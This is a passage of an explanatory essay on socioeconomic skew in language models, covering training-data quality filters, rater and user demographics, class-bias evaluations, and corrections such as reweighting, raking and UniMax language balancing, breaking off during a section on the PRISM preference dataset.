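# Correcting socioeconomic skew in AI models: reweighted data, commissioned contributions, synthetic personas and community-run projects

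## What is socioeconomic skew in a language model, and where does it come from?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A model has a socioeconomic skew when its data and behaviour over-represent the language, interests and judgements of better-off people. This can arise without anyone intending it, because better-off people have easier access to the internet and write more of the text that developers can collect. Each later step in building a model can increase or reduce the skew.

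Developers build a model in stages, starting with a pretraining corpus, the body of text from which the model first learns to predict words. Most of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A program called a quality filter estimates how good the text on each page is and removes the pages that score low. After pretraining, the model can continue any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers show several of its answers to people called raters and record which answer each rater prefers. They use these records, called preference data, in a second round of training. After the product's release, users' requests influence what developers test and improve next.

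Better-off people can have more influence on a language model at four points. They may write more of the text online, the filter that selects training data may keep more of their pages, and they may be overrepresented among the people who rate the model's answers and those who use the product. Researchers know a fair amount about the filter, something about the users, and very little about the raters' class.

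### Why class is hard to record

Socioeconomic status (SES) is a person's social and economic position. Researchers usually measure it by income, education or occupation, or by asking people where they think they stand. The standard tool for asking is the MacArthur scale, a picture of a ten-step ladder on which people place themselves, with the most privileged at the top. *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025), a survey of chatbot use, counts steps 1 to 3 as lower class, 4 to 7 as middle and 8 to 10 as upper.

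Class is harder to establish than age because no single fact determines it. Its components, such as income, occupation and wealth, don't always match. A plumber may earn more than a lecturer, and a pensioner on a small income may own a valuable house. Class categories also differ between countries, and a scheme that suits Britain is of little use for describing caste in India. Asking people to place themselves avoids some of these problems because they can weigh the components for themselves, but they compare themselves with those around them and tend to place themselves towards the middle.

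Most datasets don't record socioeconomic status (SES). Bassignana and colleagues looked at several large public collections of chatbot conversations and found none that did. Researchers instead infer SES from proxies, such as a postcode or job title. Proxies introduce their own errors, since a postcode, for example, describes the writer's neighbours as much as the writer.

### Whose pages the filter keeps

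The filter deserves the closest look because it can discard more than nine tenths of the text that survives earlier cleaning. *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper on preparing web text for training, describes the steps used to build FineWeb, a well-known public corpus. FineWeb is Common Crawl text minus adult sites, non-English pages, duplicates and obvious junk, and it holds 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only the FineWeb pages that a classifier scores as educational, holds 1.3 trillion.

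Outsiders can seldom check what companies do with their training data. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on English-language models and found that most developers had not released the scripts needed to repeat their filtering. Recent reports tend to describe the filtering in a sentence or two.

The older type of quality filter works by comparison. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the procedure. The developer picks a small reference set of text thought to be good, such as Wikipedia, and a sample of ordinary web pages. A program turns every document into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier learns to tell the two piles apart. The classifier then scores each page in the full crawl, and the developer keeps the top fraction. For an ideal classifier, the score of a page *x*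 is

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where the two *p*'s are the probabilities of finding such a page in the reference set and on the web at large. A kind of page twice as common in the reference set as on the web scores 2/3. One that is a tenth as common scores 1/11. So a page loses marks for resembling ordinary web writing as well as for failing to resemble the reference set, and a way of writing that is common among the public but rare in the reference set does badly on both counts.

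OpenAI used a filter of this type for GPT-3, released in 2020. Its reference set combined Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. OpenAI did not choose these sources to represent a population. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) tested whose writing such a filter favours by rebuilding it and running articles from US high school newspapers through it. These articles share a genre, their writers are about the same age, and each school's size and address are known, so the study could compare the filter's results with the characteristics of each school and its ZIP code. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban ZIP codes were more likely to count as high quality.

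The study also found that the filter's scores tracked neither factual accuracy nor literary acclaim. This makes it harder to argue that the filter favored school newspapers from wealthier, more urban ZIP codes simply because they were better. The study's data on wealth and education describe places, though, so the class of the individual students remains unknown.

A much larger study, *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), tried to look at people rather than places. It took 10.3 million English-language websites from Common Crawl that had an "about" page, and used that page to learn who had made the site. Organisations ran about three quarters of them. For the 2.6 million sites by individuals, the team trained a program to pick out how people described themselves ("I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother"). They then ran another random page from each site through ten filters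 that developers had used for real models. Six filters scored quality, either by comparing the page with reference text or by applying fixed rules on things like length and repetition. The other four checked whether the page was in English.

The differences between occupations were large. When the GPT-3-style filter kept only the top-scoring 10% of pages, news correspondents kept 38% of theirs and historians 34%, whereas a group with no advantage would have kept 10%. When only the lowest-scoring 10% were removed, home inspectors lost 33% of their pages and realtors 24%. With Wikipedia alone as the reference set, the filter removed 20% of dental assistants' pages.

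Home inspectors and realtors are not generally poor, which suggests that something other than class explains most of the pattern. Lucy and colleagues tested status directly by matching occupations to American ratings of prestige and to estimated salaries. Prestige correlated with the scores of all five filters that relied on reference text, at between 0.17 and 0.23. These correlations are statistically significant but small, since even 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation between occupations. Salary correlated reliably with only two of the ten filters. Subject matter had stronger effects than most of the other characteristics the team measured, especially on the quality filters. The team also expected organisations, which have editors and budgets, to score higher than individuals, but individuals scored higher on nearly every filter. A country's wealth had no clear relation to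 how its pages fared.

These filters probably sort by topic and style, which affects social classes differently because people in different jobs write about different things. That is a less serious charge than prejudice against low-income writers, but the seamstress's page is still missing from the data. *AboutMe* also covers only people who have a website, so it doesn't count those who write nothing online and are missing before any filter runs.

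The filters tested in both studies date from about 2019 to 2023. Newer filters often start from a language model's judgements of text. *QuRating* (2024), an early example, used GPT-3.5 to judge which of two texts was better on criteria such as educational value or required expertise, then trained a smaller model to reproduce those judgements. It also tested this method on the *AboutMe* sites, keeping a tenth of the pages overall. When selecting for required expertise, it kept 22% of pages from postdoctoral fellows' sites, 7% from florists' and 6% from quilters'. When selecting for facts and trivia, it kept 19% from postdoctoral fellows' sites, 7% from seamstresses' and 6% from manicurists'. *QuRating* describes these results as slightly more balanced than those of the older filters, but that balance depended on drawing pages partly at random. The gaps grew much wider when it kept only the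 highest-scoring pages.

FineWeb-Edu uses the same kind of filter. The language model Llama 3 graded sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A small classifier trained to predict those grades then scores pages, and the filter keeps those that score 3 or more. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a 200-billion-token web corpus by topic and format and measured what this filter would select from it. They also tested DCLM-fasttext, another filter, which looks for text resembling a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

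| Kind of page | Share before filtering (%) | After FineWeb-Edu (%) | After DCLM-fasttext (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Social life | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |

FineWeb-Edu tilts the corpus heavily towards educational and academic writing. DCLM-fasttext does so far less and keeps more than a proportional share of blogs and comments, so the tilt depends on the filter's design. The table sorts text by subject and format, which don't directly show a writer's class, since people of every class write about subjects such as entertainment.

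Filters respond to style as well as subject. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information unchanged. Average scores rose under all three filters they tried, from 1.19 to 1.49 in FineWeb-Edu's case. Depending on the filter, between 5% and a little over 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. Some of the rewrites may have changed more than the style, so the exact figures are uncertain, but scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined. This gives an advantage, unrelated to content, to writers who can sound like an encyclopedia, a style people mostly learn through long schooling.

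That last step is an inference, because nobody appears to have tested a current filter by the class of the people who wrote the pages. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 filters on African American Language, but that concerns race and dialect. Results for other characteristics are mixed, and a filter's general reputation is not always a reliable guide to its effect. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters over sentences that mention well-known people. A list of banned words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men, while a filter that favors similarity to Reddit-approved web pages removed 33% of the mentions of Western women and 45% of those of Western men.

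Developers still have good reason to filter, because models trained on filtered text generally do better on standard tests, as Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed. They also found that such models can beat ones trained directly on the reference set, and that strict filtering can leave a model worse at predicting the reference text. They attribute the filter's benefit mainly to removing bad pages, and only secondarily to finding pages like Wikipedia. If they are right, a filter might remove the same bad pages while discarding fewer pages by florists and seamstresses, but nobody has tested this yet.

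The makeup of a training corpus also depends heavily on the test used to choose it. "Quality" in this field means usefulness for a chosen test, so a developer who selects text to raise exam scores will end up with a corpus suited to exams. Wettig and colleagues calculated which mixture of topics would most improve small models on each of two popular benchmarks. For MMLU, a set of exam questions that demands wide factual knowledge, the best mixture was 26% science and technology and had almost no pages about social life or sport. For HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations, the best mixture was heavy on home, hobbies and sport, and had less science than the unfiltered web. A model trained on text selected by the FineWeb-Edu filter scored 56.0 on HellaSwag, while a model trained without that filter scored 57.5.

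### Who rates and who uses

Companies seldom publish anything about the class of their raters, whom they commonly hire through contractors or crowd-work platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay. The best evidence is indirect and comes from a survey by Bassignana and colleagues, who recruited 1,000 adults, nearly all of them in the United States and Britain, through one such platform, Prolific. After three pilots with 119 people, the first main round brought in 501, and so many placed themselves in the middle of the ladder that the researchers ran a second round of 380 aimed only at the lower and upper classes. An organisation that takes whoever turns up on such a platform will probably get a mostly middle-class panel that leaves out people at both ends. This does not show that raters are rich, and the researchers expect Prolific's members to lean from the middle towards the lower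 end.

The same survey is much more informative about users. People on the lower steps used chatbots less often than those on the upper steps. The researchers call this association strong because the p-value is very small, but a p-value measures the evidence that a difference exists, not its size. Their published statistic works out to a Cramér's V of about 0.18, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), which most statisticians would call modest. Middle- and upper-class respondents used chatbots more for work, study, writing and coding, while lower-class respondents used them relatively more for entertainment, brainstorming and general-knowledge questions. Smartphone access hardly differed by class, but laptops and tablets were more common among higher-class respondents, which may explain part of the pattern.

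The respondents also shared 6,482 prompts they had typed into chatbots. Prompts averaged 27.0 words for the lower class, 22.3 for the middle and 18.4 for the upper, but only the gap between lower and upper was statistically significant. The researchers guess that richer vocabularies allow shorter requests, but their own measures of vocabulary found no significant difference. Upper-class prompts were slightly more abstract. On a scale of word concreteness from 1 to 5, the averages were 2.66 for the lower class, 2.63 for the middle and 2.57 for the upper, a difference too small to notice in a single conversation. The differences in topic are more informative. On money, one lower-class user asked about "the best way to reduce my debt", while upper-class users asked about the cryptocurrency market and how long to invest.

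The respondents all work online for pay, so they know computers better than most people, and some may have invented prompts to fill the quota. The researchers expect the real class differences to be larger than those they found. If they are right, a developer who improves a model by studying how people use it will see daily users most, and daily users rank higher on the socioeconomic ladder. Testing also favours better-off users, because the tasks they reported more often, such as summarising, paraphrasing and mathematics, suit benchmarks with known correct answers. The looser conversations that lower-class respondents reported are harder to score, and their scores depend more on raters' preferences.

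### Class in what models produce

Skewed data doesn't necessarily produce a skewed model, so the model's output has to be measured separately. In *SocioEval*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to choose between two people described by little more than their class. One question was whether an upper-class or a working-class person should get a client-facing job, based on first impressions of their clothing. The 240 prompts came from 40 such templates, each used with six pairings of classes. Two researchers judged every answer and counted it as unbiased if the model refused to answer or objected to the question.

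Rates of biased answers ranged from 0.42% (one answer out of 240) for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 33.75% for Mistral's small model. Questions about lifestyle and living standards drew biased answers 25% of the time, and questions about education 2%. The low rates partly reflect refusals, since Anthropic's models declined to answer more than 80% of the time, and a model that refuses a blunt question about class can still respond to subtler cues such as an occupation or a neighbourhood. The rates also count favouritism towards any class, so they do not by themselves show that the models favour the better-off. Comparing upper class with upper-middle class produced the most bias, at 19%, while comparing upper class with working class produced 11%. This seems inconsistent with the researchers' view that bias grows with social distance, because the first two classes are adjacent. The researchers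 work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety tools, and the models date from 2025.

*SocioEval* shows that companies differ enormously in how their models handle class when a prompt names it, and that training after the corpus stage can suppress the crudest responses. It does not trace any answer back to the data. Closer to the skew itself is a finding about language: models imitate the style of higher-SES writers better than that of lower-SES writers, according to Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*

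Developers and researchers have tried four kinds of correction, which act at different stages. Reweighting makes some data count for more than other data in training. It works on an existing corpus or existing preference data, so it cannot supply what nobody wrote down. Commissioned data acts earlier, at collection, when an organisation asks chosen people to produce writing, speech or ratings, usually for pay. Synthetic personas are profiles of invented people, and a developer can prompt a model to write or answer as those people would. The output can go into the pretraining corpus or replace a rater's judgement. Community-run projects also begin at collection, but the people represented decide what to collect and keep a say in how it is used.

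## Can a text corpus be reweighted to correct the skew?

Reweighting is the cheapest of the four corrections because the developer doesn't have to collect new text or pay new writers. Pollsters have reweighted lopsided samples for decades, and the same arithmetic works for text. But pollsters can ask respondents about their income and education, while web pages rarely include any information about their author's class. Developers usually know what language a page is in, and reweighting by language has worked fairly well.

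### How weighting works

A document's weight is the share its group should have, divided by the share it has now:

$$w_g = \frac{\text{target share of group } g}{\text{observed share of group } g}$$

Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 documents, 10% of them from poorer areas, and the developer wants that share to be 30%. Each of the 100 documents from poorer areas gets a weight of 0.30/0.10 = 3. Each of the other 900 gets 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. The weights still add up to 1,000, and the poorer areas now account for 300 of that. In training, the developer can multiply the model's error on each document by the document's weight, or sample documents in proportion to their weights. With sampling, a document from a poorer area appears almost four times as often as one from elsewhere.

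The corpus still has only 100 documents from poorer areas, though, and any oddities in them now count three times over. Statisticians express this cost as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted items that would give an estimate as precise as the weighted data does. The usual formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

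In the example, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,444, so the effective size is 1,000,000/1,444, or about 692. The weighted corpus would estimate an average, such as how often people mention rent, about as precisely as 692 equally weighted documents. The effective size falls steeply when a group is rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 documents came from poorer areas, each would need a weight of 30, and the effective size would be about 105. A language model learns much more than averages, so Kish's figure is more useful for identifying where data is scarce than for predicting how well the model will do.

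Writers differ in more than one way, and a developer may want to correct for several traits at once. Kolenikov (2016), in *Post-stratification or non-response adjustment?*, explains the two standard methods to survey researchers. Cell poststratification sorts the sample into cells, one for each combination of traits, such as "rural and from a poorer area". It then scales all the weights in a cell by the same factor:

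$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i^{\text{old}} \times \frac{\text{population total for the cell}}{\text{sum of old weights in the cell}}$$

The method needs a population figure for every cell and enough data in each one. Kolenikov advises at least 50 respondents per cell, since smaller cells give erratic weights. Five traits create so many cells that only very large samples can fill them.

Raking needs only the population total for each trait separately. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 documents are rural, 20 of those come from poorer areas, and the developer also wants rural writers to make up 20% of the corpus. Weighting by area income alone leaves rural documents at about 12%. Raising them to 20% pushes the share from poorer areas from 30% to nearly 32%, so the developer corrects for income again, then for rural areas again, and repeats this until both shares stop changing. Each rural document from a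 poorer area ends up with a weight of about 4.7. Both shares now match their targets, but the share from poorer rural areas may still be wrong, because raking sets it at about 9% whether the census figure is 6% or 13%.

Survey researchers accept this because raking does nearly as well as more sophisticated methods. Pew Research Center's *Weighting Online Opt In Samples* (2018) compared several methods on 24 benchmarks, and raking alone came within 0.1 to 0.3 points of the best method.

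Both methods also assume that the people in the sample resemble those from the same group who are missing from it. This is often roughly true of surveys but more doubtful for web text, because someone from a poor neighbourhood who runs a website may have more schooling than the neighbours who don't. Tripling that website's weight gives the neighbourhood a larger share of the corpus without adding anything those neighbours would have written.

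### Temperature sampling and UniMax

Developers of multilingual models seldom set a target share for each language. They use a rule that flattens the distribution instead. If language *l* supplies *n* characters of text, temperature sampling gives it a share of training proportional to *n* raised to a power *a* between 0 and 1:

$$q_l = \frac{n_l^{\,a}}{\sum_{k} n_k^{\,a}}$$

With *a* = 1 every language keeps its natural share, and with *a* = 0 all languages get equal shares. (The "temperature" is 1/*a*.) A common choice is *a* = 0.3. In the two-group example above, this would raise the poorer areas' share from 10% to about 34%. That is close to the 30% target only by chance, because the formula doesn't use population data. A group with 1% of the text would rise to about 20%.

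The rule works worst for the smallest languages, as Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023) point out in *UniMax*. In mC4, a public multilingual web corpus, English has about 92,000 times as much text as Yoruba. With *a* = 0.3, the model spends about 31 times as long on English as on Yoruba, so it trains on each Yoruba passage some 3,000 times as often as each English one. With a training budget of a trillion tokens, it goes through the text in the smallest languages more than 100 times. A model trained repeatedly on such a small collection starts to memorise it, including any private details, and gets worse at predicting new text in that language. The damage can also spread to other languages. Chung and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times harmed performance as much as halving the size of the model.

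An alternative, UniMax, divides training as evenly as possible among languages while capping how many times the model may read any document. It starts with the smallest language and calculates an equal share of the budget. If that share would exceed the cap, the language gets only the capped amount, and the leftover budget goes to the remaining languages. UniMax then repeats this step with the next smallest language until an equal split no longer exceeds the cap. In the example, with a budget of 1,000 readings and a cap of three passes, an equal split would give each group 500. The 100 documents from poorer areas can supply only 300, so the rest of the corpus gets 700. A cap of two would have left the poorer areas with 20% of the readings.

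UniMax did better than temperature sampling on question answering and translation at all three model sizes tested, the largest with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Repetition harmed larger models more, so a weighting scheme that seems harmless in a small model may fail in a large one. Changing the cap on repetition made little difference in this experiment. Models scored 82.2 on the question-answering test with a cap of one pass through the data, 81.5 with five passes and 81.8 with ten.

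The most encouraging result is for English, which made up 47.7% of the training when languages kept their natural shares and about 1% under UniMax. The largest model's English score was only about 1% higher with the larger share. Models seem to learn much of what they need for English from other languages, and beyond a certain amount, more English text adds little. If the same holds for social groups, developers could cut the share of text from better-off writers substantially without making the model noticeably worse for them. Nobody has shown that it does, but social groups within English differ much less than languages do, so I would expect what a model learns from one group to transfer to another at least as well.

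### Guessing who wrote a page

All these methods start with a label for the group each document belongs to. Even language labels can be poor. Chung and colleagues report that only 40% of the documents filed under Marathi in mC4 were well-formed Marathi. Half were in other languages, and a tenth weren't language at all. The team therefore raised the minimum confidence score for language detection from 70% to 95%. This removed 6% of documents overall but 86% of those in Welsh, which was already scarce.

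Class is much harder to detect than language. Most pages lack proxies such as postcodes and job titles, so the only way to cover the whole corpus is to train a classifier to guess the author's class from the writing. This is also the riskiest method, because weighting multiplies the classifier's mistakes.

Suppose a classifier marks 100 of the 1,000 documents as coming from poorer areas, but only 40 of them do, and it misses 60 others that do. The developer triples the marked documents' share of the total weight, from 10% to 30%, and believes this is now the poorer areas' share of the corpus. Their true share is about 17%. The 60 wrongly marked documents from better-off areas also have their weight tripled, and they are the ones with features the classifier links to poorer writers. The effective sample size is still 692, because it depends only on the weights and not on whether the right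 documents received them.

*Data Caricatures* shows how badly a label of this kind can go wrong. The paper is about African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, but a classifier that guesses class from writing would have to work in much the same way. The researchers ran an existing AAL classifier, built on tweets, over 12 training corpora. It found AAL in 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, the least filtered corpus, 0.007% in the earlier RedPajama, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the corpus of educational pages.

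The researchers then asked three native speakers of AAL, all with training in linguistics, to check documents from a corpus called C4. They found recognisable features of AAL in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave 0.9 or more. Many of the errors were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which contain words the classifier associates with AAL but hardly any sentences. Keeping only the texts with the highest probabilities, the usual remedy for a weak classifier, would therefore have made the data worse.

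Even the correct matches often misrepresented how people speak. Roughly 12% of the AAL documents in the standard version of C4 overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. The checkers thought 51% of the texts in which they found AAL features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-generated, and others came from company social media accounts imitating AAL to sell things. The checkers also judged 24.5% of the texts to reinforce stereotypes, but they disagreed so much about which ones that the figure is unreliable. Tripling the weight of this collection would teach a model more about rap lyrics and advertising than about how most AAL speakers talk.

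The scarcity of AAL makes matters worse, because a developer would have to give each AAL document a weight of about 143 to raise AAL from 0.007% of RedPajama to just 1%. That exceeds the level of repetition that Chung and colleagues warn about, and many of the repeated documents would be mislabeled.

*Data Caricatures* also tested 16 automatic filters, which assessed features such as quality, toxicity and language, on web pages from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen were more likely to discard pages that the classifier had labelled AAL than pages it had labelled White Mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as part of their model of good writing. However, the AAL pages in this test all had a classifier probability of at least 0.8, the range in which the labels were least reliable in C4. Some of the filters may therefore have been reasonably discarding mislabelled pages, such as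 lists of rappers' names.

A second test avoided the problem by using texts of known origin. Eleven of the 16 filters favored transcripts of spoken AAL over both tweets and song lyrics, so they don't reject everything AAL speakers say. Such transcripts are rare online, so the researchers suspected that the choice of sources matters more than the filters.

C4's filter, which removes any page containing a banned word, made sentences without a form of "to be", such as "he running", much less common in the AAL that remained. The researchers suggest that such filtering may affect Southern or working-class speakers differently from other speakers of AAL, but they didn't test this.

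### Reweighting by language

Language labels are good enough for some reweighting trials. In *Lugha-Llama*, Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model trained mostly on English, on 10 billion tokens from a corpus of sixteen African languages plus English, French, Arabic and Portuguese. They balanced the languages with UniMax and used the text in the rarest ones at most four times, a limit that earlier research had found to do no noticeable harm.

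The main test was AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing would score about 25. The average score rose from 30.6 to 35.4 for the eleven African languages in both the training data and the test, and fell from 28.8 to 28.2 for five others that were only in the test. On AfriQA, a question-answering test, the average rose from 20.1 to 34.2. English scores rose from 61.4 to 65.4 on the exam questions but fell from 16.0 to 11.2 on school mathematics problems.

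The team also tried replacing 40% of the African-language text with English pages from FineWeb-Edu. Surprisingly, this raised the overall African average on the exam questions further, from 33.2 to 34.3. To find out why, they translated some FineWeb-Edu pages into Swahili and ran shorter trials. A model trained only on ordinary Swahili text scored 41.0 on the Swahili questions, compared with 42.6 when 40% of the text was English educational pages and 46.0 when 40% was translated pages. So the subject matter of the pages helped more than their being in English. Existing Swahili text lacked material that helps on the exam, and reweighting that text could not have supplied it.

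As with English corpora, though, the best mixture depends on the benchmark. AfriMMLU is translated from MMLU, and Buzaaba and colleagues acknowledge that some MMLU subjects lean towards Western and American knowledge. A test of what Swahili speakers know and care about might have ranked the same mixtures differently.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *AfriqueLLM*, with 20 African languages, about 26 billion tokens and several starting models. UniMax cut Swahili from 2.9 billion available tokens to about 1.1 billion and raised Tswana from 92 million to 368 million. English, French, Portuguese and Arabic also got about 1.1 billion each, so that the models wouldn't lose their ability in those languages. The mixture also included computer code, mathematics and machine-translated text. The table gives average test scores before and after this extra training.

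| Starting model | African languages, before | African languages, after | English, before | English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 | 49.4 | 68.1 | 60.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.3 | 47.9 | 59.1 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 | 58.8 | 76.9 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 33.5 | 59.1 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.3 | 63.6 | 83.4 | 79.9 |

Every model improved in the African languages, some enormously, but their losses in English varied widely. Llama lost 11% of its English score, while the smaller Qwen model lost nothing. Yu and colleagues attribute Qwen's results to its stronger general abilities. This is plausible, but the five models come from three companies and differ in too many ways to confirm it. Developers who rebalance a corpus therefore need to measure the loss for each model.

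The benefits went almost entirely to the languages in the mixture. In a follow-up with a newer Qwen model, the team tested five languages that the first round of training had left out, including Ewe, Twi and Wolof. Their average score went from 32.3 to 32.0. When the team expanded the training data to 50 languages, including those five, their average rose to 48.6, and scores for the original 20 languages did not fall. If social groups behave like languages, raising one disadvantaged group's share of the data will do little for another. But social groups may well behave differently, since a poor farmer and a poor shop assistant who share a language have far more in common than speakers of Twi and Wolof.

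Neither project shows how much of the improvement came from the weights. Both models were trained on billions of extra tokens in African languages, and neither team trained a comparison model on the same text in its natural proportions. When Yu and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on the balanced text without code, mathematics or translations, its translation score rose from 52.5 to 65.8, but its scores on mathematics and exam questions fell slightly. Adding the omitted material reversed those losses. The best evidence on weighting itself is still the comparison by Chung and colleagues, which found gains, but much smaller ones than those in the table.

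Language is also a weak proxy for class. Every large language has rich and poor speakers, so giving Swahili text more weight boosts a professionally staffed news site as much as a market trader's blog.

### What happened to poorer households

*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024), one of the larger studies of training mixtures, uses household income to check its results. It covers models that learn to match pictures with captions, which developers often train only on pictures with English captions. The Google DeepMind team compared that practice with training on captions in all languages, and with training on the same worldwide pictures after machine-translating every caption into English. Each model was trained on 10 billion picture-caption pairs, so none benefited from longer training.

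One of the tests was Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from 63 countries that records each household's monthly income. The English-only model named the object correctly in 29.9% of pictures from the poorest households (less than about $200 a month) and 62.4% of pictures from the richest (about $2,000 or more). Training on worldwide pictures with translated captions cut this gap by about a sixth, from 32.5 points to 27.4. The reduction came from dropping a language filter, without using any information about the income of the people in the training pictures.

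Average accuracy on Dollar Street rose by much less, from 48.5% to 50.0%. The worldwide model did better on pictures from Africa and South America and worse on those from Europe and North America. Since the poorest households in the collection probably live mostly in poor countries, some of the income gap may be a gap between countries. When captions were left in their original languages rather than translated, average accuracy was only 48.8%, hardly different from the English-only result, perhaps because the test used English words for the objects.

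Results on standard benchmarks showed the opposite. On ImageNet, a widely used test whose pictures come mostly from a few Western countries, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 68.2%. A developer who looked only at ImageNet would have kept the English filter without noticing that it disadvantaged poorer households.

Pouget and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of data in different proportions. English-captioned pictures are already part of the worldwide set, so mixing amounts to giving them extra weight. The team reported the results for landmarks around the world and for ImageNet:

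| Training mixture | Landmarks (% correct) | ImageNet (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8 | 70.4 |
| 5 parts English to 1 part worldwide | 46.4 | 70.3 |
| Equal parts | 48.3 | 69.7 |
| 1 part English to 5 parts worldwide | 49.7 | 68.9 |
| Worldwide only | 49.5 | 68.2 |

Making one-sixth of the training data worldwide raises the landmark score by 2.6 points and lowers the ImageNet score by about 0.1, which is within the normal variation between training runs. An equal mixture achieves most of the benefit and lowers the ImageNet score by less than a point. This fits what Chung and colleagues found for English text, which is so plentiful that a sizeable share can be removed before performance in English suffers. Pouget and colleagues did not report results for these mixtures by household income, so it is unknown how much of the improvement for poorer households would remain in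 a 5-to-1 mixture.

### Weighting tweets by income and education

None of these projects trained a language model on text weighted by its writers' socioeconomic status. The nearest case is *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues, 2019), a public health study that used the words in 6 million users' tweets to predict health and wellbeing in 2,041 American counties. Twitter's users are not a representative sample of any county, so the researchers tried to correct for that by weighting.

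They estimated each user's age, gender, income and education from their tweets, compared the results with census figures for the county, and gave larger weights to users from under-represented groups. They then computed the county's weighted average use of each word and used those averages to predict deaths from heart disease, suicides, life satisfaction, and the share of adults in poor or fair health. Unlike a developer who reweights a training corpus, they could check their weights, because better weights should bring the predictions closer to official statistics and survey results.

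Standard weighting mostly made the predictions worse. Without weights, the average correlation between predicted and actual figures was 0.640. Weighting by income lowered it to 0.599, and raking on income and education together lowered it to 0.591. Weighting by education alone raised it slightly, to 0.648.

Part of the problem was that the income estimates were systematically wrong. They correlated with people's true incomes at only 0.41 and were pulled towards the average of the program's training data. The program estimated the typical Twitter user's income at about $36,000, well below the census figure of $48,000 for the typical county, while surveys put it at nearly $59,000, well above that figure. Weights based on the program's estimates would therefore tend to boost users with higher estimated incomes, when the sample already had too many better-off users. A developer who estimated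 authors' incomes from web pages could make the same mistake and increase the skew.

The other problem was small groups. Some counties had as few as 100 users, and the team had to divide them among ten income brackets. If only one of 100 users fell in a bracket that held 10% of the county's residents, that user got a weight of 10, and their vocabulary could distort the county's average.

Giorgi and colleagues made three adjustments. They stretched the income estimates so that their national spread matched survey data on Twitter users. They merged neighbouring brackets until each held at least 50 users. They also pulled extreme weights back towards 1 by adding a few imaginary users, distributed among the brackets in the same proportions as the county's residents in the census. With ten imaginary users added to the county of 100, the lone user's bracket has two users out of 110, and the weight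 drops from 10 to 5.5.

With all three repairs, weighting by income and education raised the average correlation to 0.676. The correlation for life satisfaction improved most, from 0.445 to 0.542, with income weights alone. When the team only stretched the estimates, income weighting reached 0.625, still worse than no weighting. Most of the improvement came from merging the sparse brackets. The team tried many combinations of settings and kept those that best predicted the same four outcomes, so the final figures are probably slightly too high.

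The repairs could be applied to a training corpus fairly easily, but it would be harder to check whether they worked. Giorgi and colleagues needed real county figures to discover that their first weights did harm. A developer has no official record of how a fairly weighted language model should write, and skewed models can score better on the usual benchmarks, as happened with ImageNet. The developer would at least need a sample of text whose writers had stated their income or education, to measure the classifier's errors and test the finished model. Collecting such a sample means asking people, which is far easier with the raters who judge a model's answers than with the people who wrote billions of web pages.

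## Does feedback from a more representative group of people change the model?

Developers can also correct a model's skew by changing who rates its answers. They can ask raters about themselves and recruit until the pool resembles the population, or accept any raters and weight their judgements afterwards. Either method changes the model only if people from different groups prefer different answers and training captures those differences.

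### Who took part in PRISM

Most public collections of preference data record little or nothing about the raters. The best-known exception is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking adults, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, the platform Bassignana and colleagues also used. They paid £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes. In the United States and Britain, they sought samples that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas to stop the countries with the most Prolific workers from dominating.

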